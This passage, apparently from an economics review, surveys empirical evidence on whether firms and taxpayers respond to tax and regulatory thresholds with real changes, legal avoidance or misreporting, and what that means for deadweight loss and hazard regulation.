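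Firms that could get below a threshold do not always do so. In 2012 Vietnam sharply increased the penalty for breaking existing labour rules at firms with at least 10 formally contracted, paid employees. Naugler (2026) built a model in which such firms turn to unregulated labour arrangements or put only some of their workers on formal contracts, but found no bunching just below 10 formal employees in the tests.

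### Small real responses and easy avoidance

A small real response may be a poor measure of how willing firms are to change what they do. In the invented example, when every route is open, only firms of up to 106.25 shrink, because relabelling is cheaper for larger firms. When relabelling is closed and the audit risk is 50%, firms of up to 118.75 shrink. If firms are spread evenly across these sizes, three times as many shrink, and each gives up three times as much on average. The total real response is therefore nine times as large, although giving up a unit of size still costs 0.8.

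An economist who saw only the original situation might conclude that firms find it very hard to change their size. The small changes in work and saving during the 1980s are ambiguous in the same way, and Slemrod argues that statistical analysis generally cannot separate people's preferences from the cost of avoidance. Researchers can separate them only if they observe something that affects that cost, such as a change in the law that closes a popular scheme but leaves tax rates alone.

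For the same reason, Slemrod warns against treating the responsiveness of taxable income as a constant of human nature. It depends partly on how governments enforce taxes and what they choose to tax. An estimate made while avoidance is easy may therefore be a poor guide to how taxpayers will respond after a government makes avoidance hard.

### When one route closes

The clearest evidence that people switch from one response to another comes from Ecuador. In 2011 and 2012, its tax authority wrote to almost 8,000 firms that had declared less revenue than customers, banks and other third parties had reported for them. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that most of the firms did nothing, and only 10% to 20% filed an amended return.

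When the letter stated the missing amount, firms that adjusted their revenue raised it by 93 cents for each missing dollar. But amending firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. A firm with a gap of $100,000 would have added about $93,000 of revenue and $89,000 of costs, so its taxable profit would have risen by less than $4,000. The letters concerned past years, so the firms could change only what they reported. They tended to add costs that were hard for the authority to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

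Some of these costs may have been genuine. Officials in Ecuador looked for firms with suspiciously low profits relative to revenue, so a firm that hid revenue had a reason to leave real costs off its return too. If it had to admit more revenue, it could add those costs back. Either way, when the authority stopped firms from lowering their taxable profit by one method, they used another. Carrillo and colleagues cite a similar result from the Philippines, where stricter enforcement against one method of avoiding customs duties led importers to switch to a different one.

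By contrast, *Tax evasion and tax avoidance* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2022) found that wealthy Norwegians paid more tax after disclosing hidden foreign assets. It studied about 1,500 people who came forward under an amnesty between 2008 and 2016, after Norway began signing agreements to exchange information with tax havens. The tax they paid rose by about 30% compared with similar taxpayers and stayed higher for at least four years. If they had simply replaced evasion with avoidance, their tax bills would hardly have changed.

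The researchers also looked for avoidance directly. Wealthy Norwegians can legally pay less tax by holding assets through a company, buying property or unlisted shares that the wealth tax undervalues, or moving abroad. Apart from a small rise in new holding companies before disclosure, the former evaders did not increase their use of these methods. This was true even of the people who disclosed the most, so the fixed cost of avoidance does not seem to explain the result. It was also true of those who had previously avoided the least, who probably still had unused opportunities. The researchers may have missed other forms of avoidance. *Offshore Tax Evasion and Wealth Inequality*, a study of a Dutch amnesty, likewise found a lasting rise in declared wealth and only a moderate shift towards avoidance in later years.

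The cost model is consistent with both results. Under a proportional tax, a person avoids tax until the marginal cost of avoidance equals the tax rate. Giving up evasion need not change that cost or the rate, so it need not lead to more avoidance. Alstadsæter and colleagues note that it could increase avoidance by pushing someone into a higher tax bracket, but the wealthy may already be in the top one. In Ecuador, by contrast, taxable profit depended on both revenue and costs, so a firm could restore the profit it wanted to report by changing either one.

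The routes are even closer substitutes at a notch. A firm that gets below the threshold by one route saves nothing more by using the others, but if that route closes, it can save the whole lump sum by finding another. The Norwegian evidence is therefore only a weak reason to expect little switching at a notch.

Avoidance and evasion can also affect each other's costs. A taxpayer looking into an illegal tax shelter may find a barely legal one at little extra expense, which makes avoidance cheaper. Evasion can also make further evasion riskier. Steven Klepper and Daniel Nagin found in American data that the more taxpayers misreported on one line of a return, the less attractive it became to misreport on others, because a second false entry could expose the first.

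The economist Frank Cowell showed that legal avoidance can expose evasion in a similar way. In *Tax Sheltering and the Cost of Evasion* (1990), he analysed taxpayers who can both evade tax and shelter income legally. Suppose the tax rate is 40% and a shelter costs $6,000 plus 10 cents for each dollar sheltered. Each sheltered dollar then saves 30 cents after the variable cost, so the shelter is worth buying only for someone with more than $20,000 of income. A person who reports $15,000 and uses the shelter has therefore given the tax authority a reason to look for unreported income. Some people who shelter income may give up evasion to avoid attention. Cowell argued that in some cases taxpayers might divide completely into those who only shelter and those who only evade.

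## Misreporting at tax and employment thresholds

As Slemrod warned, most studies of how people respond to tax measure only what taxpayers report. Some later studies compared declarations with a second source, such as payroll records, or used an accident of timing to separate what people declared from what they did. They found that at several thresholds, much of the response was a change in the declared figure alone. At those thresholds, the authorities relied heavily on figures that the regulated people or firms supplied.

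### Income that someone else reports

The standard model of evasion predicts that people will hide more income when the authority is less likely to find it. Henrik Kleven and colleagues tested this in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), using an experiment in which the Danish tax authority audited randomly chosen taxpayers. Taxpayers evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported, but on about 37% of the income that no third party reported. American audits similarly found that taxpayers had reported 99.5% of their wages but only 41.4% of their self-employment income.

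Some of the American gap may reflect the kind of person who chooses self-employment. Thresholds allow a fairer test because people just above and just below them are usually similar, and the law sometimes changes how much proof they must supply without changing their tax rate.

### Donations without receipts

One such threshold applied in Cyprus, where taxpayers could deduct charitable donations from taxable income but needed receipts only for claims above a set amount. Clifford and Mavrokonstantis (2019) studied the country's tax records for 1999 to 2010 in *Tax Enforcement Using a Hybrid Between Self- and Third-Party Reporting*. Until 2003 the receipt-free amount depended on salary. People who earned just under 10,000 Cypriot pounds could claim £100 without receipts, and those who earned just over 10,000 could claim £150. Average claims jumped by about £35 at the 10,000-pound cutoff, or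 £0.70 for each extra pound that needed no receipt.

The jump could still have meant that better-paid people gave more. The switch to the euro in 2008 helped to resolve this question. By then the limit was £150 for everyone, equivalent to about €256, but the tax authority set the new limit at €300, or about £175. It announced this on the tax form, which came out after the end of the year, when people could still choose how much to claim for 2008 but could no longer change how much they had given.

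A new cluster of claims nevertheless appeared at £175 for 2008. It was 64% as large as the 2007 cluster at £150, and most of the people in the old cluster moved to the new one. Clifford and Mavrokonstantis conclude that at least 64% of the response to the limit was a change in reporting only. The true share may be higher, since some people took another year or two to move.

These claims were not necessarily false. A donor who gave £200 and lost the receipts could honestly claim £150 under the old limit and £175 under the new one. But by 2007 about 27 times as many people claimed £150 as would have without the limit, and lost receipts seem unlikely to explain all of them. "Reporting response" is the safer term because the tax records cannot show how much each person actually gave.

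People do not always exaggerate when nobody checks. Clifford and Mavrokonstantis cite a Danish study by Gillitzer and Skov, who found little sign that taxpayers had overstated their donations before charities began to report them directly.

### Wealth tax returns with less detail

France had an annual tax on large fortunes until 2017. Taxpayers valued their own assets, and no third party reported the assets' values. Until 2011, everyone who owed the tax had to list each asset and attach supporting documents. The government then let people with less than €3 million file a short return that gave little more than their total wealth. In 2013 it lowered the limit to €2.57 million.

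*Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities* (Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues, 2026) followed all French wealth taxpayers from 2006 to 2017. A cluster of taxpayers formed just below €3 million when that became the limit for the short return. When the limit moved to €2.57 million, the cluster disappeared and a new one formed just below the new limit. €2.57 million was already a tax bracket boundary, but no cluster had formed there before the limit moved.

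Wealth normally grows from year to year, so the researchers compared growth rates. Their control group had between €2.71 million and €2.78 million in 2012, too much to get below the new limit easily. Among people who had been just below the limit, reported wealth grew 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the control group's experience would predict. This gap was about 20% of the control group's growth rate. Only about 14% of the people just below the limit responded, but they cut their reported growth by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

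The gap between reported and expected wealth then widened, because anyone who wants to stay below a fixed limit has to leave out each new year's growth. In 2013 the people who stayed below the limit reported 4.7% (about €124,000 each) less wealth than expected. By 2017 the shortfall was 9.8% (about €271,000 each), which saved each person €2,435 a year in tax. Reported wealth did not fully recover even where the government brought back the detailed return, because people did not correct their earlier figures.

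Could these people really have saved less? Garbinti and colleagues found no matching change in the income that third parties reported for them, although they describe this test as somewhat underpowered. Other evidence also suggests misreporting:

- People who stayed below the limit had owned relatively more property and fewer financial assets, and property is easier to undervalue.
- Large gains in their financial assets pushed them over the limit, but gains in their property did not.
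- The last digits of their declared totals were less random than those on detailed returns.

They might also have wanted to avoid paperwork or protect their privacy, although they had to keep the records anyway in case of an audit, and the tax authority already held much of the information. A less burdensome return should also have encouraged more people to file instead of staying below the exemption threshold, where the tax itself began. But in 2017 about 41% of the taxpayers expected just above that threshold were missing, compared with 40% in 2010, before the short return existed.

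Across everyone near the limit, the short return reduced reported growth by 0.28 percentage points. The largest effect of a change in tax rates at any bracket boundary was 0.03 points, so Garbinti and colleagues describe the response to disclosure as ten times larger. Part of this difference arises because the bracket boundaries were kinks, where people just above have little to gain by moving below, whereas the limit was like a notch, since crossing it meant losing the short return altogether. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that wealthy people ignore tax rates, but much better evidence that what they report depends on how much detail they must give.

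### Businesses that stay below a limit

France also let self-employed people use a simplified tax regime if their revenue was below a limit, which in 2012 was €32,600 for services and €81,500 for retail. They reported only their revenue, and the tax authority deducted a fixed percentage for costs. From 2009 many could instead choose a "super simplified" regime, with a single flat-rate payment that covered income tax and social insurance.

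Aghion, Gravoueille and colleagues (2024), in *Tax Simplicity or Simplicity of Evasion?*, found people clustered just below the revenue limit in both regimes. They added up the surplus of people in the revenue bands closest to the limit, using bands €500 wide for services and €1,000 wide for retail. The surplus was 1.13 times the number of people they expected in each of those bands, on average, in the simplified regime and 2.6 times in the super simplified regime. The expected numbers are less certain than usual because the tax records do not consistently show revenue above the limit, so the researchers had to extrapolate from people with lower revenue.

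Some of the revenue figures declared just below the limit look invented. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to end in a zero than they would have been without the limit. In couples where both were self-employed, the higher earner appeared to shift income to the other when close to the limit. In 2011 the tax authority audited 1,162 randomly selected people in the simpler regimes and found that 30% had understated their income, by an average of €580, while fewer than 1% had overstated it. It otherwise rarely audited such people, because each owed so little.

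Aghion and colleagues estimate, however, that simplicity itself was worth between €162 and €235 a year to people in the simplified regime, and between €651 and €942 to those in the super simplified one. A plumber who turns down jobs in December to avoid keeping full accounts is making a real response, so the clusters probably reflect both real responses and misreporting.

In 1995 the Spanish tax authority set up a special unit for companies with revenue above €6 million. These companies had to provide more information and were audited more often, but crossing the threshold did not change their tax rates. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez analysed company accounts from 1999 to 2011 in two chapters of Almunia Candela's *Size-Dependent Policies and Firm Behavior* (2013). They found a cluster of companies just below €6 million and estimated that companies had cut their reported revenue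 by up to 7.5% during the boom years before 2008. The response was weaker in the recession that followed.

To find out whether these companies had produced less or only reported less, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at their costs. A company that makes less should need less of most inputs. But the companies just below the threshold seemed to overstate what they spent on materials and understate what they spent on labour. This is consistent with companies hiding part of their sales, paying some wages off the books and inflating their purchases to reduce their taxable profit. A company that replaced employees with outside suppliers could show a similar pattern, so the costs alone do not prove evasion.

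### The spike at 49 employees

French payroll records give a more direct check on misreporting. Firms with 50 or more employees must hold elections for a works council, which represents the staff, and must share some of their profits with employees. Far more firms declare 49 employees on their tax returns than declare 50. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculates each firm's size from the records employers send to the social security system for every worker. The spike at 49 disappears in these records, even though the paper uses the same definition of size as the tax return.

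| What happens at 50 employees | By declared size | By size in payroll records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Spike at 48–49, then a drop | No visible break |
| Firms with a works council a year later | Rise from about 25% to 60% | Almost no jump |
| Firms that pay out a share of profits | Clear jump | No clear jump |
| Firms whose size stays the same the next year | Two to three times as common just below | No such pattern |

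Declared and recalculated sizes rarely matched exactly, even far from the threshold. But the share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one employee, firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on. Some firms with more than 70 employees still declared 49.

Random errors in the payroll data cannot explain the pattern. If many firms really had 49 employees, such errors would make some appear to have 50 and others 48. The firms that appeared to have 48 would then seem to have overstated their size by one, but Askenazy and colleagues found no such group.

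Employers usually faced no penalty for a false headcount on the tax return, whereas false payroll records could lead to heavy fines. The headcount on the return generally did not affect their tax, so tax inspectors did not check it, and labour inspectors used a different definition of firm size. Yet it was often the only figure the public could see. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that a trade union looking for firms without a works council had to rely on it. A firm that used a false headcount to avoid holding elections was still breaking labour law.

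The legal definition of size was also hard to apply. In one case, employees went to court in 2009 to claim a share of profits for 2005. An auditor appointed by the works council calculated that the firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. France's highest civil court settled the matter in the employees' favour only in 2017.

The government already had much better evidence in its own payroll records. A reliable second source does little to prevent misreporting if the people who enforce the rule do not use it.

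### Lost growth or false declarations

Before this research, the spike at 49 had served as evidence that regulation stops French firms from growing. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the distribution of firm sizes to estimate what the rules cost. In models of this kind, firms stay at 49 because crossing the threshold is expensive, so the cost can be inferred from the distortion around it. The same cost then applies to all larger firms that must follow the rules.

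Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. According to Askenazy and colleagues, Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4% of French national income, which would have been €92 billion in 2019. The result is sensitive to assumptions about wages. In a 2013 draft, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1% of national income if wages could adjust freely, and above 5% if they could not fall.

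If most firms that report 49 employees actually have more, the calculation counts false reports as decisions not to grow, even though misreporting costs a firm much less than staying small. Garicano and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that employers could not cheat when declaring employment to the tax authority. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the authority had no reason to check the figure, and that the French statistics office had found it unreliable enough to replace in its own data.

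False declarations can easily look like real responses. In a thesis chapter, Almunia Candela reported that firms declaring 49 employees were about half as likely to grow the next year, and that firms just below the threshold had more fixed assets per employee than those just above it. Almunia Candela suggested that they might be using more equipment instead of hiring. But a firm with 53 employees that declares 49 would also appear to have 8% more assets per employee than it really has. Askenazy and colleagues found in the payroll records that firms declaring 49 employees grew as much as those declaring 50 or more.

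The threshold may still have affected real employment. Firms that understated their size had been growing unusually fast beforehand, so it is hard to know how they would have grown without the threshold. In the payroll records, the size of firms just below the threshold varied slightly less from year to year, which may be a small real response. Many firms seem only to have delayed the duties. Ten years later, those that had understated their size were almost as likely as the others to declare 50 or more employees.

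The duties also cost firms money. Firms that declared between 40 and 49 employees made about €6,400 in profit per employee, compared with €5,300 for those that declared 50 or more. For a firm of 50, the difference is about €55,000 a year. Askenazy and colleagues attribute roughly €40,000 of it to works councils and profit-sharing. Much of that money goes to employees, so the owners lose more than the economy does.

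## When real responses are large

French firms could very easily understate their headcount, so few needed to shrink. Real responses should be larger where false reports are difficult or the activity is easy to change. To test this, researchers need to know what people did and what they declared, but tax records rarely show both. A group of Italian economists avoided this problem by running a laboratory experiment.

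### A notch in the laboratory

For *Tax Notches in the Lab* (2025), Bernasconi, Buso and colleagues recruited 510 students at Ca' Foscari University of Venice. In each of 12 rounds, a student had two minutes to move up to 48 on-screen sliders to the centre of a bar, earning €1 for each one placed correctly. The first two rounds were practice, and the students received their after-tax income from one of the other ten, drawn at random.

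Half of the groups paid a flat tax of 40%. The others faced the same notch as in the dominated-region example, with a tax of 10% on incomes up to €10 and 40% on the whole of any larger income. The dominated region therefore ran from 11 to 15 sliders. The instructions pointed this region out, and students could see their running total.

| Tax | Could students under-report? | Students | Rounds with exactly 10 sliders | Rounds with 11–15 sliders |
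|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 40% | No | 123 | 3% | 30% |
| Flat 40% | Yes | 129 | 2% | 27% |
| Notch at €10 | No | 125 | 24% | 13% |
| Notch at €10 | Yes | 133 | 10% | 26% |

The notch led more students to stop at 10 whether or not they could under-report. The share who stopped there exceeded the matching flat-tax group's by about 21 percentage points when they could not under-report, but by only 8 points when they could. This supports Slemrod's suggestion that real responses may have been small in the 1980s partly because people had easier ways to pay less tax.

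The remaining real response came mostly from honest students. In the notch group that could under-report, students who declared everything stopped at exactly 10 in 26% of rounds, compared with only 4% for students who under-reported. People who are unwilling to under-report seem to behave much like people who have no way to do it.

Students could keep more money on average by underreporting than by reporting honestly. The computer audited 10% of reports and charged a fine of twice the unpaid tax. A student who placed 16 sliders and reported honestly would keep €9.60. Reporting €10 would leave the student with €15 if there was no audit and €4.20 if there was one, or €13.92 on average. Reporting nothing would leave €14.72 on average, yet students reported nothing in only 24% of rounds, with or without the notch.

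About 24% of the reports in this group were for exactly €10. Bernasconi and colleagues calculated an excess of about 16 percentage points over the flat-tax group that could also under-report. They attributed 43% of this excess to changes in effort and 57% to changes in reporting.

The notch reduced effort mainly among students who would have placed slightly more than 10 sliders and instead stopped early. Reporting changed mainly because students who would have reported less than €10 raised their reports to the threshold. Students earned more than €10 but reported less than €10 in 43% of rounds under the flat tax and 26% under the notch. They earned more than €10 and reported exactly €10 in 5% of rounds under the flat tax and 14% under the notch. Reports above €10 were about as common in both groups.

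Many students at the threshold were therefore hiding less income than they would have under the flat tax. On average, students hid 39% of their income with the notch and 49% without it. A cluster of reports just below a threshold doesn't necessarily mean that the threshold increased evasion. But the notch also cut the tax on incomes up to €10 from 40% to 10%, which made it cheaper to report that much. A threshold that only adds duties above it would not give people this reason to be more honest.

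The real response was easy to see at the threshold but small overall. When nobody could under-report, students placed an average of 15.8 sliders with the notch and 16.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

An experiment with students can show that a notch changes real activity and that a chance to cheat weakens this effect, because the groups differed mainly in the rules they faced. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a business. A student loses nothing by stopping work on a slider, whereas a firm that turns away a customer may lose that customer for good. The students earned only €13.50 on average, including a fee for turning up, though Bernasconi and colleagues cite evidence that higher stakes and other kinds of participants do not substantially change such results. The students also had no legal way to relabel or retime their income, so the experiment could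 not test the responses at the top of Slemrod's ranking.

### Finnish traders below the VAT threshold

The strongest case for a large real response outside the laboratory comes from very small businesses in Finland. From 1995 to 2015, businesses there with annual sales below €8,500 did not have to register for value-added tax (VAT). Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2016), in *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms*, used tax records for 2000 to 2013 and found a large cluster of businesses just below the threshold. The surplus was about three times the number they expected in an average €100 band of sales there.

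Two reforms help show what the businesses were avoiding. Until 2003, a business that crossed the threshold owed VAT on all its sales. With sales of €10,000 and no deductible costs, it would have paid €2,200. A relief scheme cut this to €250 in 2004, but the cluster hardly shrank. In 2010 the government made the relief easier to claim and let small businesses file one VAT report a year instead of twelve. The cluster then shrank by about 40%.

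Harju and colleagues concluded that businesses were avoiding the paperwork more than the tax, and kept this conclusion in the published version, *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives* (2019). Some owners may not have known about the tax cut, since only about 30% of businesses just above the threshold claimed the relief before 2010. But a simpler tax cut had no clear effect either. When the VAT rate for hairdressers fell from 22% to 8% in 2007, their cluster changed no more than that of beauty salons, whose rate stayed the same.

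To find out how businesses stayed below the threshold, Harju and colleagues looked for signs of hidden sales. A business that hides sales is larger than it appears, so it should have unusually high wages, equity and expenses for the sales it declares. Equity did not jump at the threshold, wages differed by only €56, and expenses were lower just below it than just above. They also found little sign of owners splitting their businesses. Owners of partnerships and corporations just below the threshold had slightly more firms each, but most of the businesses were sole proprietorships, which an owner cannot split in this way for tax purposes. The researchers inferred that the businesses had mainly cut their real output.

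This argument works by elimination, and the test for hidden sales is weak for these businesses. A hairdresser who leaves 20 haircuts off the books has used little except time, so the missing sales would barely show in wages and expenses. Most of the businesses had no employees, and those with the lowest expenses relative to sales clustered the most. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe black-market work.

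The response did last. Almost a quarter of the businesses in the €1,000 band just below the threshold were still in it a year later, compared with about 10% in nearby bands. Harju and colleagues also compared labour-intensive industries in Finland with those in Sweden, which had no VAT threshold. Between 2005 and 2013, the average sales of Finnish businesses just below €8,500 did not grow, while those of similar Swedish businesses grew by 10% to 15% a year. But these are also declared sales, so the Finnish businesses may have grown without reporting it.

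### South African companies that moved with the threshold

Two of the Finnish researchers also co-wrote *How do small firms respond to tax schedule discontinuities?* (Boonzaaier, Harju and colleagues, 2019), which reached the opposite conclusion for small South African companies. Until 2012, these companies paid corporate tax of 10% on profits between about 60,000 and 300,000 rand and 28% on any profit above that. They clustered tightly around the upper limit, although it was only a kink.

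In April 2012 the government raised the upper limit to 350,000 rand and cut the 10% rate to 7%. The cluster at 300,000 rand disappeared immediately and a new one formed at 350,000. The researchers took this as a sign that companies had changed what they reported, because a company cannot know exactly how much its customers will buy or what its costs will be. Companies that changed their real activity should have adjusted more slowly and been more scattered around the limit.

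The companies' costs were a second test. Among companies that moved from the old limit to the new one, declared sales rose by 14.5% but expenses by only 5.2%. Companies that reached the new limit but had not been at the old one increased their sales by 13.8% and their expenses by 17.9%. The companies that moved from the old limit may therefore have begun to declare sales they had previously hidden. Their cash holdings also rose by about 35%, far more than those of comparable companies.

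Based on the usual relationship between sales and costs, Boonzaaier and colleagues estimated that real growth would have raised the relocating companies' expenses by about 9%. But there were fewer than 200 of these companies, and the 5.2% figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 9% is well within the margin of error. The contrast with the newly arriving companies is better evidence.

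Some of the response was probably legal avoidance. Companies at the limit had fewer accumulated losses than companies near it, which suggests that they had used past losses to bring their taxable profit down to the limit. The study concludes that reporting explains a significant part of the response, but does not quantify the split between reporting and real activity.

Profit is also easier to adjust on paper than sales, since a company can change its declared sales, declared costs or use of past losses. That may explain some of the difference from Finland. But a response as fast as South Africa's would be weaker evidence of adjustment on paper in a one-person business, because a sole trader can take on a few extra jobs within weeks. The Finnish cluster also shrank soon after the 2010 reform.

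### Why most Pakistani employees stayed put

People who would gain from a real response may not make one. In Pakistan, about 90% of the wage earners expected in the dominated region stayed there because of frictions, the obstacles to responding.

By scaling up the observed bunching, Kleven and Waseem estimated that without these frictions, wage earners near the notches would reduce their earnings by 2% to 5%, and the self-employed mostly by 5% to 15%. These estimates are probably too low, because people further above a notch gain less by moving below it, so an even larger share of them may not move.

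People can respond this way without being very sensitive to tax rates. Kleven and Waseem estimated that a 1% increase in the share of extra earnings that wage earners keep would raise their earnings by about 0.05% or less. Near the notch at 700,000 rupees, the estimated response was about 12,000 rupees and the dominated region was about 11,000 rupees wide, so wage earners there would have been responding almost entirely to the lump sum they lost by crossing the notch.

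Frictions should weaken as contracts end and people learn the rules. In the Venice group that faced the notch and could not cheat, the share of rounds that ended in the dominated region fell from 16% in the earlier paid rounds to 7% in the last three. Part of this fall came from practice with the sliders, since the share of rounds ending in the same range also fell under the flat tax, from 34% to 23%. Learning may be slow or incomplete outside the laboratory, since Pakistanis who had been in a dominated region before were more likely to be in one again.

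### What favours a real response

Third-party reporting is the best-supported explanation for large real responses. In the Venice experiment, making misreporting impossible more than doubled students' real response, though an employer's report only makes misreporting harder. The estimate that two-thirds of Pakistani wage earners' response was real also supports this explanation. That estimate could be too high, but it could also be too low, because a worker with other income might cut their wages to bring *total* income below a threshold, and the wages their employer reports would not cluster there.

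But third-party reporting mostly covers employees, who often cannot choose how much they work. Such reporting can therefore make a larger share of the response real while the total response stays small.

Shrinking costs a firm less when it is close to the threshold, as in the worked example of a firm just above a notch. The evidence for this is mostly theoretical. In Venice, women placed fewer sliders than men under the flat tax, so more women risked ending up in the dominated region. When nobody could cheat, women were 14 percentage points more likely than men to stop at exactly 10, though this could also reflect some other difference between the two groups. None of these studies measured how the mixture of real and reporting responses changes with distance from a threshold.

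Real responses also tend to be larger when the activity is easy to adjust. Finnish sole proprietors clustered more than corporations, and service businesses more than those in other industries, which fits the idea that people who control their own hours can easily work less. But the same people can often hide cash payments easily, so some of the clustering may be evasion.

A large burden justifies a more expensive response, and a lasting one can't be avoided by moving a transaction to another date. Harju and colleagues estimated that VAT paperwork cost a small business about €1,600 a year, nearly a fifth of sales at the threshold. Some owners might well turn down work to avoid that. But a lasting burden can also make it worth paying once for a new legal structure, so it clearly favours real responses over retiming, but less clearly over other forms of avoidance. The evidence that the size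 of the burden matters is also mixed, because the cluster of Finnish firms below the threshold persisted after a very large cut in the tax.

A company might first understate its sales and later reorganise so that it really is smaller. None of these studies shows that happening. The South African data end in the year the limit moved, and the Finnish study has no measure of hidden sales. In Venice, both kinds of bunching lasted throughout the experiment, but each session took only about 90 minutes.

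Two of the French studies followed people or firms for longer and found no such sequence. The wealth taxpayers' understatements grew each year, with no sign of a real change. Many of the firms that had understated their headcount later declared 50 or more employees instead of shrinking.

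## Why the kind of response matters to a regulator

When a threshold is meant to limit a hazard, the regulator needs to know whether firms respond with real changes or with avoidance or evasion. Tax officials rarely know how much of a fall in reported income after a tax rise is lost work and how much is avoidance or evasion. For a tax whose only purpose is to raise revenue, one influential argument holds that they do not need to know, because each dollar of lost taxable income does the same economic damage whatever the cause. Even for taxes, that argument has exceptions.

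### One number for every response

Economists measure the damage as deadweight loss, the harm a tax does to taxpayers beyond the revenue it raises. Suppose the tax rate is 40%, and an employer can spend a dollar either on wages or on an untaxed perk, such as a better office. The wages leave the worker 60 cents after tax, so the worker prefers a perk worth more than that. The last dollar spent on perks therefore buys something worth only about 60 cents, and 40 cents of value is lost. Working fewer hours does the same damage, because the worker gives up a last dollar of output for leisure worth 60 cents. As in the avoidance model, people use each way of reducing their tax until its marginal cost equals the tax rate.

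Feldstein (1999), in *Tax Avoidance and the Deadweight Loss of the Income Tax*, used this equality to estimate the total loss from a single elasticity. Let *t* be the tax rate, and let *E* be the percentage rise in taxable income when the share of each extra dollar that people keep, 1 − *t*, rises by 1%. The deadweight loss per dollar of revenue is then roughly

½ × *E* × *t* / (1 − *t*).

At a tax rate of 40%, and with Feldstein's value of 1.04 for *E*, each dollar of revenue costs taxpayers an extra 35 cents. Feldstein put the loss from the American income tax as a whole at up to 30% of revenue. Arnold Harberger's 1964 estimate, which counted only changes in work, was about 2.5%.

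Feldstein applied the argument only to untaxed pay and deductible spending. He excluded illegal evasion and changes in timing, the response at the top of Slemrod's ranking. Slemrod and Yitzhaki later extended the argument to evasion, provided that a person's response neither benefits nor harms anyone else.

### When part of the cost goes to someone else

That condition often fails. Chetty (2008) pointed out in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?* that some of the costs of avoidance and evasion are transfers to other people. When an evader pays a fine, the government gains the same amount. An executive who takes a better office instead of a raise shares some of the benefit with colleagues and successors. Income shifted from the personal to the corporate tax base still yields corporate tax.

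Suppose again that the tax rate is 40%, and that a small rise in the rate reduces reported income by $1,000. If people work less, society loses about $400. It also loses about $400 if they shelter the money at a marginal cost of 40 cents per dollar in lawyers' and accountants' time. If they hide the money instead, at a marginal cost per dollar of 4 cents in inconvenience and 36 cents in expected fines, only the inconvenience is a loss to society, so the total is about $40.

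For a mixture of responses, Chetty's formula for the loss is equivalent to

*t* × [*m* × (fall in reported income) + (1 − *m*) × (fall in true income)],

where *m* is the share of the marginal cost of sheltering that uses up real resources. In the example of hidden income, *m* is 4/40, or 0.1. If people earn $200 less and hide another $800, the loss is 0.4 × (0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $200), or $112. Feldstein's method would give $400.

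Chetty's rough figures suggest that *m* can be small. Offshore banks charged about 0.2% of the balance to set up and maintain a $1 million account, and law firms charged about 2% to set up a trust of that size, while the top American tax rate was about 40%. These fees are average costs, and sheltering one more dollar may cost more. At the other extreme, someone who buys a bigger house only for the tax deduction wastes nearly the full tax rate on the last dollar spent. The published version of the paper, Chetty (2009), adds that some people overestimate the cost of sheltering and so shelter too little for Feldstein's equality to hold.

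Russia introduced a flat income tax of 13% in 2001. Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues estimated that much of the resulting rise in reported income came from reduced evasion. Their evidence implies a deadweight loss of 13.1% of revenue if the costs of evasion are all real resources, but only 3.9% if they are all expected fines, according to *The Taxable Income Elasticity and the Implications of Tax Evasion* (Bakija, 2011).

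Even cheap evasion matters to a treasury, which must set a higher tax rate to collect the same revenue. The higher rate discourages work among people who do not evade.

### Responsiveness as a policy choice

The kind of response also determines what a government can do about it. If people work less because of a tax, Bakija notes, the government can do little except cut the rate. If they avoid or evade the tax, the government can close loopholes or audit more returns.

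Slemrod and Kopczuk built this choice into a model of the best income tax. In their main example, people divide their spending among many goods, and the government decides how many of them to tax. The elasticity of taxable income then equals the share of spending that escapes the tax. A tax that covers 60% of spending has an elasticity of 0.4, and one that covers 80% has 0.2. By Feldstein's formula, the broader tax causes half as much deadweight loss per dollar of revenue at the same rate. But a broader tax costs more to administer, so the government should stop broadening it when the extra cost outweighs the benefit. Auditing more returns involves a similar trade-off.

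A government that overlooks this choice may cut the top rate because taxable income responds strongly to it, when it would do better to broaden the base and keep the rate high. The American reform of 1986 broadened the base and restricted tax shelters, which may be one reason economists found weaker responses to the tax increases of 1990 and 1993. Differences in method could also explain some of the change.

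### Revenue thresholds and hazard thresholds

Feldstein's argument does not apply to thresholds meant to protect people other than the firm and its customers, because a firm's response can harm those people in ways the firm ignores. Lawmakers also usually want less of a hazard they regulate, whereas they want people to keep earning the income they tax.

In an invented example, sites that store more than 50 tonnes of a flammable liquid must install sprinklers and blast walls, which halve the expected harm from a fire. Without them, each tonne stored adds one unit of expected harm. A firm with 60 tonnes has five options.

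| What the firm does | Tonnes declared | Tonnes on the site | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the safeguards | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Removes 10 tonnes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lawfully transfers 10 tonnes to a sister company on the same site | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Leaves 10 tonnes off its declaration | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Switches to 50 tonnes of a liquid twice as dangerous | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Relabelling and misreporting don't change the hazard. Removing 10 tonnes reduces it, but the firm then no longer has to install the safeguards, which would have reduced it more. Switching to another liquid is also a real response, but it doubles the harm per tonne while lowering the quantity that the law measures. A regulator who stopped all avoidance and evasion could therefore still end up with a more dangerous site.

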